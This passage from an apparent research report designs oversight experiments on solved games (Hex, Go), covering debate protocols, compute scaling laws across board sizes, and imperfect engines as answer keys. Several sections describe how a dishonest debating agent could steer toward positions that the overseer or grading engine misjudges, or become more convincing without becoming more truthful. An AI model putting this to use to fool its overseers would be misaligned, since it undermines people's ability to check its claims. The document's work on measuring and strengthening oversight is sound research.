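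A second copy of the agent always opposes the claim. After the claimed move, the overseer gets one of the following kinds of help and then states the probability that the claim is true:

| Condition | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Alone | the position and the claim only |
| Consultancy | eight more plies, with the agent choosing both sides' moves |
| Single critique | one reply by the opposing copy |
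| Short debate | eight more plies, with the two copies moving in turn |
| Long debate | sixteen more plies, with the two copies moving in turn |
| Random opposition | eight more plies, with random replies to the agent's moves |

The last condition is a control, because a position eight plies later may be easier to judge no matter who chose the moves. To measure what a skilled opponent adds, the experimenter has to compare the short debate with random opposition. The experimenter should also report separately any lines that end in a win before the planned number of plies.

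With 1,000 false claims, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Every condition uses the same positions. If two conditions lead to different verdicts about as often as in the earlier Hex example, the margin of error on the difference in catch rate is about 1.9 points. That is small enough to detect effects of the size that Elasky and colleagues found.

The solver then marks each line, which distinguishes the overseer's misreadings from the honest side's mistakes. The long debates contain at most 32,000 positions. At a tenth of a second per position, Pons's solver could mark them all in about an hour. At a minute per position, the same check on 7×7 Hex would take about three weeks on one machine.

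The experimenter can also sort the false claims by how many replies refute them and how soon the opponent can then force a win. If a single critique works only when the win is a few moves away, then whether single critiques succeed on code probably depends on how easily a judge can check a failing example. If it works just as well when the win is many moves away, the overseer is probably trusting the critic without checking. The true claims can test this, because the opposing copy objects to those too, and an overseer who trusts every critic will reject them.

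In a second stage, the experimenter could train the agents against the overseer, as Kenton and colleagues did, and let them add written comments. The solver would not affect the rewards. The experimenter would use it to check the agents' claims at regular intervals and see whether the agents become more truthful or only more convincing.

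## Scaling laws across Hex board sizes

A result from a solved board is useful for larger boards only if it changes with board size in a predictable way. The best evidence of such a pattern comes from Hex, where Jones measured how the strength of AlphaZero programs depends on training compute and board size. Those programs only played the game, but fitting a curve to results from small boards and using it to predict results on larger ones could also work for overseers.

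### Two hundred models on seven boards

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3, the smallest size that makes an interesting game, to 9×9, the largest on which MoHex plays perfectly. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Each training run produced up to 21 snapshots, for a total of 2,800. On each board, every snapshot played every other one 1,024 times, half as Black and half as White, for a total of about 700 million games across all boards.

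The experiments took little computing time because the program ran thousands of games in parallel on graphics cards. Training took about 500 GPU-hours on a consumer card, and the matches took another 100. The fastest 9×9 agent came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in about three hours.

To anchor the ratings at perfect play, Jones had the best agents play 128 games against MoHex, whose rating is fixed at zero. The agents scored about even. With 128 games, the 90% interval around an even score is about 7 percentage points either way, or 50 Elo.

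An agent can score evenly against MoHex and still misjudge many positions that arise after a blunder. Human players usually let the second player swap sides after the first move, which cancels the first player's advantage, but Jones left this rule out. Black moves first and so wins with perfect play, which means two perfect players each win as Black and lose as White. An agent can therefore match MoHex by playing Black's side perfectly from the empty board.

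### The fitted curve

For each board, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat at the level of random play, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens out again at perfect play. If $b$ is the length of the board's side and $C$ is the compute, the fitted formula is

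$$\text{plateau}=-270\,b+570$$

$$\text{incline}=510\,\log_{10}C-430\,b-4400$$

$$\text{Elo}=\min\bigl(0,\ \max(\text{plateau},\ \text{incline})\bigr)$$

The plateau is the rating of random play, which falls further below perfect play as the board grows. On the incline, ten times as much compute adds 510 points, and each extra row subtracts 430. The last line keeps the rating between random play and perfect play. For example, $10^{15}$ operations on a 9×9 board give a rating of −620, or a score of about 3% against a perfect player.

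By the same numbers, an agent needs about 7 times as much compute ($10^{430/510}$) for each row added to the board, because it has to win back 430 points.

Jones rounds the slope to 500 Elo and says a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the games. Paul Christiano pointed out that doubling compute has the same effect in a very simple model, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this kind of independent sampling as a yardstick for language-model agents, because it gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. The Hex slope is steeper, at 510 Elo per tenfold increase, and doubling the compute gives a score of 71%. The Hex agents therefore gained more from compute than they would have from extra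 independent attempts.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the text, Jones writes that each additional row increases the distance from random to perfect play by 500 Elo and the compute needed to beat random play fourfold. But the fitted values give 270 Elo and a factor of $10^{160/510}$, or about 2. The latest version, from 15 April 2021, still contains both sets of numbers.

The 500-point figure is inconsistent with the other figures in the text. An extra row lowers an agent's rating by 430 points at a given compute. If it lowered random play by 500, the agent would be further above random play on the larger board, and beating a random player would take less compute there instead of four times as much. An appendix also puts the whole range on 9×9 at about 2,000 Elo, close to the formula's 1,860. The figure of 270 is therefore safer to use.

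### Predicting boards the fit has not seen

Jones tested whether small boards predict large ones by fitting the curve to boards up to a certain size and comparing its predictions with the results on the larger ones. This required a separate test because the formula above uses data from all seven boards. The prediction error was small from the start and fell exponentially as the fit included more boards.

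If this works, it would save a lot of compute. The compute limit for a training run on 6×6 was $4\times10^{14}$ operations, or 0.4% of the limit on 9×9. An experimenter could therefore run most experiments on small boards and use the larger ones only to check the predictions.

The test was less strict than a prediction made in advance, because Jones had already trained the agents on every board and had tried several formulas before choosing this one. A formula chosen with the 9×9 results in view is more likely to fit them, even if its parameters come only from smaller boards.

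A study at Google DeepMind tested its predictions on much larger training runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They turned scores into Elo ratings by comparing every pair of agents on the same 1,024 game levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. They fitted a straight line to results from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations and used it to predict ratings at 10 and 100 times the largest of these budgets:

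| Game | Compute beyond the fit | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

At 100 times the compute, both predictions were about 80 points too high. Part of the error may come from network size, since Zheng and colleagues trained only the size their formula recommended. But the error was small compared with the hundreds of points the agents gained. Raw game scores were much harder to predict than Elo, especially in Craftax.

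### An extrapolation to 11×11

The usual 11×11 board has two more rows than the largest one Jones used. In the formula, each added row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so the requirement rises 49-fold, from about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations on 9×9 to $8\times10^{17}$ on 11×11. If training time grows in proportion, three hours on one card become about six days.

An error of 80 Elo, as in the video games, would change the required compute by a factor of only 1.4, because the Hex curve is so steep. On much larger boards, small errors in the factor per row compound. If the true factor is 8 instead of 7, then 11×11 needs 64 times the 9×9 compute instead of 49 times. For 19×19, which has ten more rows than 9×9, the estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly four.

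An experimenter could check two of the predicted figures without a solver, using only matches between agents. By the fitted values, an 11×11 agent should start to beat a random player at about $1.6\times10^{13}$ operations and then gain 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute.

Nobody can confirm that the agent reaches perfect play at the predicted point, because no solver can compute perfect play on 11×11. A single loss as Black would prove the agent imperfect, since the first player can always win, but even after a thousand wins as Black, a stronger opponent could still find a flaw that the others missed.

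The missing anchor also makes the ratings hard to interpret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that in a game without draws, a player's strength against a fixed opponent could in principle rise without limit. A high rating against a known program therefore doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

Measuring Elo upwards from random play can't replace having a perfect player, because it relies on the same extrapolation. The formula puts perfect play on 11×11 at 2,400 Elo above random play, but adding 500 points per row to the formula's 9×9 value, as the paper's text suggests, gives 2,860. An experimenter who used the wrong figure would misjudge the level of perfect play by 460 points, equivalent to an eightfold difference in compute.

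### Trading training for search

All the ratings so far come from agents that searched 64 positions before each move, in both training and matches. Jones also took snapshots of networks trained on 9×9 boards and varied how many positions they searched before each move in matches, from 1 to 512. More search made the same network substantially stronger, up to a limit.

Training and search could replace each other at a steady rate. With ten times the training compute, an agent could keep its rating using about one fifteenth of the search. At that rate, an agent that needs 512 positions per move could manage with about 34 after ten times the training. To do without search, it would need about 200 times the training compute.

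Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

Search can make a large difference in chess too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network trained from random play in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Against versions of the chess program Stockfish, the network had a rating of 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 Elo for each tenfold increase in search.

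In an oversight experiment, players with the same Elo may not be equally good overseers. On 9×9, a well-trained network with little search can have the same Elo as a weaker network with a lot of search, but the well-trained one will probably judge claims better if each relies on its network's own estimate. An experimenter who builds overseers for several board sizes should keep the amount of search fixed, as Jones did in the main experiment, or the results may mix the effect of board size with the effect of search.

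### Other games have other slopes

Dividing an Elo slope by 400 turns it into the exponent that relates playing strength to compute. Neumann and Gros calculated this exponent for Hex from the data that Jones published and got about 1.3, more than twice their figure of 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. For Oware, the game of moving seeds between pits, they found only 0.37, though training problems make that figure less reliable. The differences have large practical effects:

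| Game | Exponent | Score with 10 times the compute | Compute needed for a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 95% | 6 times |
| Independent sampling | 1 | 91% | 10 times |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 78% | 66 times |
| Oware | 0.37 | 70% | 500 times |

An experimenter who applied the Hex slope to Connect Four would expect an agent with six times the overseer's compute to lead by 400 points, but the actual lead would be about 170.

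Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games or from the networks, since their study changed only network width while Jones changed width and depth together. Neumann and Gros also warn that better training settings could change their exponents, and they consider the straight-line pattern more important than the exact numbers. The slope for a new game has to come from experiments on that game, preferably with the same kind of network throughout.

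The scaling pattern can also fail to hold. Jones found no sudden jumps in Hex with more compute or on larger boards, but suspected that the game's simple rules might be the reason. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, lost to it at $3\times10^{14}$ and was ahead again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller one could train more on the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

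### Agents that got worse as they grew

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that in Oware and checkers, Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak was below perfect play. On a board with no solver, an experimenter could easily mistake such a peak for perfect play.

The proposed cause is that checkers and Oware both remove pieces during play, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a checkers board. AlphaZero agents seem to learn the most common positions first, and in most games those are openings. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings too, but from about the 164th onwards, more than 80% are endgames.

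Larger Oware networks predicted the results of these endgames better than smaller ones, but predicted the results of openings worse. The largest network's estimates for openings improved early in training and then got worse, while its endgame estimates kept improving. This tradeoff is bad for a player because a short search can usually find the right move when few seeds are left, whereas a mistake in the opening can decide the game.

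*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* suggests an explanation. As the agents improve, games from the same opening start to end differently, so the network has to keep relearning the values of openings. Endgame values hardly change, because the result is already nearly decided. A large network can learn many endgames, and it may settle into a state that fits them well but prevents it from recovering what it knew about openings.

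This explanation is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the effect is harder to see in checkers, where the shift towards endgames is more gradual. In their earlier study, Neumann and Gros had suspected that the problem came from how they fed Oware positions to the network. They saw the same failure in a toy game and fixed it with an easily added precaution, letting a new network generate training games only after it had beaten the current one.

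If the explanation is right, Hex should be less vulnerable. Stones never leave the board, so the game has a huge number of possible final positions, few of which recur. Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up in the same way, and their agents kept improving as they got larger until they came close to perfect play. This is a reason to prefer these games to checkers for predicting results across board sizes.

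### Moving a network to a different board

Jones trained separate networks for each board size. A *fully convolutional* network can play on several sizes unchanged because it applies the same small filters at every point of the board. It estimates who is winning by combining the results from all the points into a single number.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained one such network for 20 hours on each of several Hex boards. They then moved each network to the other sizes without further training and had it play 300 games against the network trained there. The table shows how often the transferred network won:

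| Trained on | Played on 7×7 | Played on 9×9 | Played on 11×11 | Played on 13×13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | – | 38% | 15% | 77% |
| 9×9 | 22% | – | 56% | 100% |
| 11×11 | 20% | 30% | – | 100% |
| 13×13 | 5% | 1% | 0% | – |

The 9×9 network played at least as well on 11×11 as the network trained for that board, winning 56% of 300 games, though that is only just distinguishable from an even score. On 13×13 it won every game, partly because the 13×13 network was weak and therefore a poor baseline. Games on larger boards take longer, so that network completed fewer rounds of training in its 20 hours.

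The network trained on 7×7 won only 15% of its games on 11×11, so what a network learns on a board with a fast solver doesn't automatically carry over to the usual board. After another 20 hours of training on 11×11, it won 81%. By then it had trained for twice as long as its opponent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting on a smaller board.

Other network designs can also handle different board sizes. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes a network by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv that treats the board as a graph of connected points and can play Othello on boards from 5×5 to 16×16. In *AlphaViT* (2024), a single network handles several games and board sizes, and networks trained on small boards adapted well to larger ones after some extra training.

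Networks like these would let an experimenter use the same overseer on every board. It could learn to judge claims on 7×7, with MoHex's solver checking its answers, and then judge claims on 11×11 with the same weights. But Soemers and colleagues measured only how often the networks won. A network can keep choosing good moves on a larger board while its estimates of who is winning become unreliable, and match results would not show this.

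### An overseer needs its own curve

All these laws describe players, and a stronger player isn't always a better judge, as Neumann and Gros's Connect Four agents showed. The Hex formula also leaves out the agent's claims and the help the protocol provides, which both affect an overseer's accuracy.

The formula itself shows why a rating gap cannot stand in for accuracy. Suppose that on each board the experimenter trains an overseer with $10^{15}$ operations and an agent with $10^{16}$. The predicted ratings, with perfect play at zero, are:

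| Board | Overseer | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8×8 | −190 | 0 | 190 |
| 9×9 | −620 | −110 | 510 |
| 11×11 | −1,480 | −970 | 510 |

On 7×7 the agent and the overseer both play perfectly, so the overseer has nothing to learn from the agent about how to play. The gap between them is 510 points on both 9×9 and 11×11. But the agent scores about 35% against a perfect player on 9×9, and would score less than half a percent on 11×11. On the larger board it would therefore make many more mistakes when defending a true claim, and its opponent in a debate would miss more refutations of a false one.

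The overseer's accuracy could fall for these reasons while the Elo gap stays the same. It could also stay steady if the agents' mistakes on the larger board are easy to spot. The only way to find out is to have the overseer judge claims on several board sizes, check its verdicts with a solver, and fit a curve to the results.

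## Strong engines in place of a solver

No solver can cover the whole board in Hex beyond 9×9 or Go beyond 5×6, so an experimenter needs another way to grade an overseer's verdicts. The closest alternative to a solver is an *engine*, a strong game program that estimates who is winning and can be wrong. An engine used in place of a solver is a *substitute oracle*.

To justify trusting a strong engine, an experimenter first has it evaluate positions that a solver can handle and counts its errors. If there are few, the experimenter then uses the engine on positions slightly beyond the solver's reach. This assumes that the error rate stays about the same, which is more plausible for a board with one extra row than for a board with ten.

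A program's reputation is not a reliable measure of how often it errs. In the seed-moving game Awari, also called Oware, people assumed that the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, were almost perfect. Researchers solved the game in 2002 and found that the two programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*).

### KataGo against perfect endgame play

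Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which builds on AlphaZero's method. They found exact answers on the full 19×19 board by using endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. A solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results to find perfect play in endgames more than 60 moves long.

The tests used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. The tests also used modified versions with clearer boundaries between the areas, 126 positions from perfect play of nine of these problems, and 371 positions built from parts of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo chose a wrong move, averaged over five runs. "Search" means up to 100 visits, where each visit examines one position.

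| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| 22 modified problems | 64.5% | 59.1% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| 126 from perfect games | 21.6% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 371 from parts of one problem | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With the same network and the same amount of search, KataGo's error rate ranged from 0.3% to 26.4% depending on the positions. The number of good moves probably explains much of this variation. Many of the easier positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the hard problems have only one or two. Oversight experiments favour positions with few good moves, where KataGo did worst.

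Errors also accumulate over a game. When KataGo played against the solver from the 126 positions, using 500 visits per move, it threw away the win in 9.2% of games. That is more than five times its error rate on single moves with 100 visits.

Many of the mistakes came in endgames with long corridors of empty points, where several moves have nearly equal values. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. In one problem only a single move wins, and KataGo's search never converged on it. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went to a losing move, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move. If an agent had correctly claimed that the winning move wins, KataGo would have marked the claim false.

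In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search continued. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. Husna and Müller increased the search in ten steps, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily to about 60% correct on the hard problems, but the strong network improved at first and then got worse.

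KataGo was also better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In 125 of the positions from perfect games, one move was clearly worth the most. With the strong network and 100 visits, KataGo kept the win in 97.6% of these positions but chose the most valuable move in 85%. An experimenter can therefore rely on it more to judge whether a move keeps the win than to judge whether any other move is as good.

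### Checks in chess, Hex and 5×5 Go

Chess has exact tables for endgames with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used the three- and four-piece tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. More training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of correct moves. In some positions, though, the network alone picked the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

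The evidence for Hex comes from whole games, in which the best agents that Jones trained scored about even against MoHex (128 games per board, ±7 percentage points). Against a perfect player, an agent that loses a fraction $e$ of its 64 winnable games as Black, and all 64 games as White, scores $(1-e)/2$. A score of 43%, the lower end of the margin, gives $e = 14\%$, so an engine can lose one in seven of its winnable games and still appear even with a perfect player.

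An engine may also have had little training on small boards. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* follows one optimal game on the solved 5×5 board and compares each move with KataGo's analysis. The two mostly agree, but KataGo ranked the optimal move second several times. At move four it rated another move 1.5 points better, although both moves lead to the same three-point result. More search helped with a later misjudgment in the same game. The paper suggests that KataGo erred because it had hardly trained on boards this small. An engine's error rate on solved boards may therefore be higher than on the somewhat larger boards where the experimenter wants to use it. It could also be lower, because the larger boards are harder.

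### Building an opening book with an engine

David Wu, KataGo's creator, used the program to build opening books for 7×7, 8×8 and 9×9 Go, covering both area scoring, as in Chinese rules, and Japanese-style scoring. These books contain estimates, whereas the Connect Four books store exact values.

White usually receives extra points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second. In each book, komi equals the margin by which Black seems to win with perfect play, so the best lines end in a draw. Under area scoring this is 9 points on 7×7, 10 on 8×8 and 7 on 9×9. Under Japanese scoring each figure is one point lower.

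An ordinary search spends most of its effort on moves that already look good, so it may barely examine a surprising refutation. KataGo's website describes how its books avoid this problem. The program starts from the empty board and expands up to 64 positions per round, chosen partly for importance and partly for uncertainty. At each position, it bans the moves already in the book and runs a search of about 15,000 visits. It adds the best remaining move to the book, bans that move too, and runs a shorter search of about 7,500 visits to evaluate the rest. Building the 7×7 book took thousands of rounds.

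Wu also directed the search towards lines that human analysts had considered best, and towards difficult refutations. The books for the two scoring systems exchanged positions, so the search for each book had to examine every move treated as important in the other.

### Where 7×7 agrees with human analysis

Under area scoring, KataGo gives the same result for 7×7 as earlier human analysts, a nine-point win for Black. Under Japanese scoring, analysts had also settled on nine points, but KataGo gives eight. The difference comes from a White move they had missed, a probing cut at move 12. The cut makes an earlier connecting move playable, though most analysts had rejected that move. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) dates this discovery to 2020, before the books. A research team had come close in 2011 with another program, but its published analysis did not record who would move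 last, which usually decides the extra point.

KataGo and human analysts agree less on which moves achieve the best result. In one early position, analysts had concentrated on two moves, but KataGo rates at least four as optimal under area scoring. One of the extra moves is a strange-looking cut that an earlier article had left as an exercise for readers. In a later position, KataGo rates 12 moves as equally good. An experimenter who asks whether a particular move keeps the draw relies on these move ratings, which have less support from human analysis.

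The main 7×7 lines hardly changed while the book grew fifty-fold. The errors Wu's method corrected were in side variations, or deep in lines where the player had another good move. In one case, KataGo's ordinary analysis misjudged a position involving a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other, and the book's forced search found the right evaluation. In the forum post *KataGo 7x7 Opening Books*, Wu, writing as lightvector, hoped the book was "close to perfect in practice" but warned of uncertainty in positions where both sides had made mistakes.

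### Evaluations that changed

On 8×8, evaluations changed much earlier in the game. As the book grew, several important variations in the first five to ten plies switched between drawn and lost. Some positions that looked exactly even after millions of visits turned out to be lost. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that evaluations of some sharp positions can be wrong even after that much search.

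Wu's first attempt at a 9×9 book, in early 2023, failed because KataGo kept finding refutations of its own moves. He then spent about three months training a network for 9×9, using practice positions that included known misjudgments. In some tests, the new network was up to 200 Elo stronger than KataGo's usual ones. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, it probably has different blind spots and judges a few variations worse than they do.

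This network changed the assessment of one of Black's first moves, the 3-4 point, which is three lines from one edge and four from another. Earlier networks rated the move playable, and searches of hundreds of millions of visits had not found a refutation. The new network found a reply for White that seems to win. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* still treats the question as open, but the book leans towards a loss for Black. Anyone who had used the older networks to check the claim that this opening draws would probably have marked it true.

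In February 2026, Wu made the 9×9 books about 70% larger. Most opening lines that the earlier version rated as drawn stayed drawn, and most moves that it rated as bad were rated even worse. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports many positions whose evaluation flipped from winning to losing, all of them seemingly fairly deep in the tree. Other moves were rated better than before, including one that had looked bad and became a possible but fragile draw. Wu knew of no major opening that the update had refuted.

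The main openings are therefore the safest source of labels, but oversight experiments need positions that follow a mistake, and the book's evaluations changed most in such side variations. Wu suggests using the engine's estimated winning chance to recognise doubtful labels. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he points out that this estimate would be 0, 50 or 100% for a solved position, so a figure of 70% means that the engine has not resolved the position. On 9×9, such figures appear as early as move two.

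The older versions remain online, so an experimenter can measure how many labels changed between versions. Suppose two versions label each position as a win or not, and they disagree on 4% of positions. One version must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 2%. It could be much higher, because disagreements don't reveal positions that both versions label incorrectly.

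### One board beyond the proofs

KataGo's website also has books for smaller boards, made by a contributor called Friday9i. The 2023 book for 6×5 Go gives Black a four-point win under area scoring. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proved that result for the same board and the same rule against repeating positions. An earlier proof under a simpler ko rule had already given four points, so the book's figure was not a blind prediction.

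The choice of ko rule can change the winning margin substantially. On 4×7, Black wins by 28 points under the simpler rule used by earlier solvers, but Kharma and Schintke proved that the margin is only 12 under the stricter rule that no earlier position may recur. KataGo's area-scoring books use the stricter rule. An engine that follows it could therefore appear to be wrong by 16 points when compared with a solver that doesn't, even though each is right under its own rule. Such cases seem to be rare, since the two rules gave the same value on every other board Kharma and Schintke could compare except 2×2.

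The next test would be 6×6, where KataGo's book also gives Black four points under area scoring, but nobody has a proof. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving it would take at least $10^{14}$ search steps, or about 50 days on one of their 192-thread machines, and they consider it out of reach for now. A solution would let researchers check KataGo on one more board than the earlier proofs allow. A full solver could also evaluate positions after mistakes, and checking KataGo on those would give better evidence of its value for oversight than checking its result for the empty board.

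### What a test without errors shows

Suppose an engine evaluates the 445 Hex positions that Boige and colleagues labelled and gets them all right. Its error rate need not be zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent positions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

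For 445 positions, this limit is about 0.7%, so a set of 1,000 labels could contain about seven errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require the engine to evaluate about 3,000 positions without an error. The Hex solver would need about two days to label that many positions at a minute each.

Whole games give much less information. If one of Jones's agents won all 64 of its games as Black against MoHex, it could still lose up to 4.6% of such games. Testing a program for faults takes much less computation than playing games against a perfect opponent, so many more tests can be run and the upper limit on the failure rate can be far lower. For example, Kharma and Schintke deliberately made their solver reuse wrong proofs 62,260 times. None of these faults changed a result, so the chance that such a fault changes a result is at most about 5 in 100,000.

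The upper limit on the true error rate is higher for an engine that makes a few errors in testing. Five errors in 445 positions is a rate of 1.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. In the test by Husna and Müller, KataGo with the strong network and search made about two errors on the 126 positions from perfect games. By the same calculation, its true error rate could be as high as about 5%. The real uncertainty is greater, because those positions come from only nine problems and so are not independent.

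These limits hold only for positions drawn in the same way as the test set. Solving more 7×7 positions makes the estimate for 7×7 more precise but does not measure how much the error rate changes on 11×11. Testing the engine on several solved sizes can at least show whether its error rate rises across those sizes.

### Marking an overseer with a faulty answer key

An imperfect engine also distorts the overseer's score. Suppose every claim is true or false, the overseer is right with probability $a$, and the engine is wrong with probability $e$. The engine marks the overseer correct when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

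$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

An overseer who is right 80% of the time, marked by an engine that is wrong 5% of the time, gets a score of $0.76+0.01$, or 77%. An experimenter who knows $e$ can undo the effect:

$$a=\frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

If the experimenter knows only that the engine's error rate is between 0 and 10%, and measured accuracy is 77%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to about 84%. Engine errors also shrink the measured differences between protocols. At a 5% error rate, a true lead of 4 percentage points is measured as 3.6, and the experimenter needs nearly a quarter more positions to detect it as reliably.

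The effect changes direction when the overseer and the engine tend to make the same mistakes. Let $s$ be the chance that the overseer is wrong on a position that the engine gets wrong. Measured accuracy is then

$$m=a+e(2s-1)$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.2 if the errors are independent, and the formula again gives 77%. If the overseer shares all of the engine's mistakes, $s$ is 1 and the score rises to 85%. The score is too high whenever the overseer shares more than half of the engine's mistakes.

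The overseer and the engine are likely to share mistakes if the overseer is a small AlphaZero-style network and the engine is a large one, because both learn from similar games. The worst case is using the same engine as both the agent and the answer key. Whenever the agent sincerely makes a false claim, the claim is scored as true, and an overseer who correctly rejects it loses a point. A protocol that taught overseers to defer to the agent would therefore score very well.

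The same problem arises in research on how well people and programs play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo with 1,000 visits to identify errors by professionals and by other engines. They acknowledge that this may favour engines that share KataGo's design.

Engine errors distort the measured catch rate, the share of false claims an overseer rejects, more than they distort overall accuracy. Suppose 95% of the agent's claims are true, and an engine with a 5% error rate labels them true or false. The engine wrongly labels 4.75% of all claims false and correctly labels another 4.75% false, so half of the apparent errors are true claims. An overseer who catches 60% of the false claims and rejects 2% of the true ones would appear to catch only 31%. Even with an engine error rate of 0.7%, which is still consistent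 with a perfect score on 445 positions, the measured catch rate would be 53%.

Using equal numbers of true and false claims greatly reduces this distortion. With the same 5% engine error rate, the measured catch rate would be about 57%, close to the true 60%. The balance will be only approximate, because the experimenter needs the engine to find the true and false claims.

### Rare failures that averages hide

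An engine with a low average error rate can still get one kind of position wrong nearly every time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo in over 97% of games. KataGo was playing at a superhuman level, and ordinary matches had shown no sign of a weakness that large.

Random testing is bad at finding such failures. If an engine misjudges one position in 10,000, it has a 96% chance of making no errors on 445 random positions. Such rare errors hardly matter if the experiment also uses random positions, because few labels will be wrong. But in a debate, the players choose which positions arise. A dishonest agent that has learned to steer towards confusing positions may reach those the engine misjudges far more often than random sampling would.

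The strength of this effect depends on what the agent learns from. If it learns only from the overseer's verdicts, it has no direct reason to look for the engine's mistakes, though it may find those the overseer shares. If the reward also depends on the engine's marks, training will favour any claim the engine wrongly accepts. Experimenters should therefore keep the engine's marks out of the reward, as they would a solver's.

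In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that adding examples by hand had corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge. But rare failures remain, because positions can combine in too many ways for the examples to cover them all.

### Deeper search, different engines and narrower claims

One answer to this objection is to search longer before labelling each position. This worked for Leela Chess Zero on average, but it is not enough on its own, because extra visits help little if they all go to the wrong move. Husna and Müller's strong network did worse with the deepest searches, and the opponents trained by Wang and colleagues still won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits per move.

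The method behind the opening books is more promising, because it forces the engine to examine moves it would otherwise neglect. An experimenter could apply it to each test position by banning the engine's top move, searching again, and repeating this for the next few moves. If the answer changes, the original label was unreliable. This method corrected many errors in the books but missed some, since later versions still changed evaluations.

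An experimenter can find other errors without knowing the correct result. Rotating a Hex position 180 degrees does not change who wins, so if an engine predicts different winners for the two versions, one prediction must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this kind of test to chess engines and gives examples of contradictory evaluations by Leela Chess Zero. Passing the test is only weak evidence that an engine is right, because it can make the same mistake in both versions.

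Another answer is to use several engines, which helps most if they fail on different positions. Suppose two engines are each wrong on 5% of positions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of positions, and only 0.3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If instead each engine is also wrong on half of the positions the other gets wrong, they agree on 95% of positions, but 2.6% of those labels are wrong. High agreement may therefore be a sign of shared mistakes.

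Go engines may be too similar for one to check another reliably. Wang and colleagues' opponents also beat other superhuman engines without further training. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions of which player would control each point with those of Leela Zero, another Go program. This comparison guards against quirks of one network, but both programs learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. Wu's special 9×9 network isn't independent either, because its training began from KataGo's usual networks. A more independent check would use an engine with a different search method or a different kind of network, such as the one that *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes. Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish are such a pair in chess. On solved boards, the experimenter can measure how often two engines make the same mistake.

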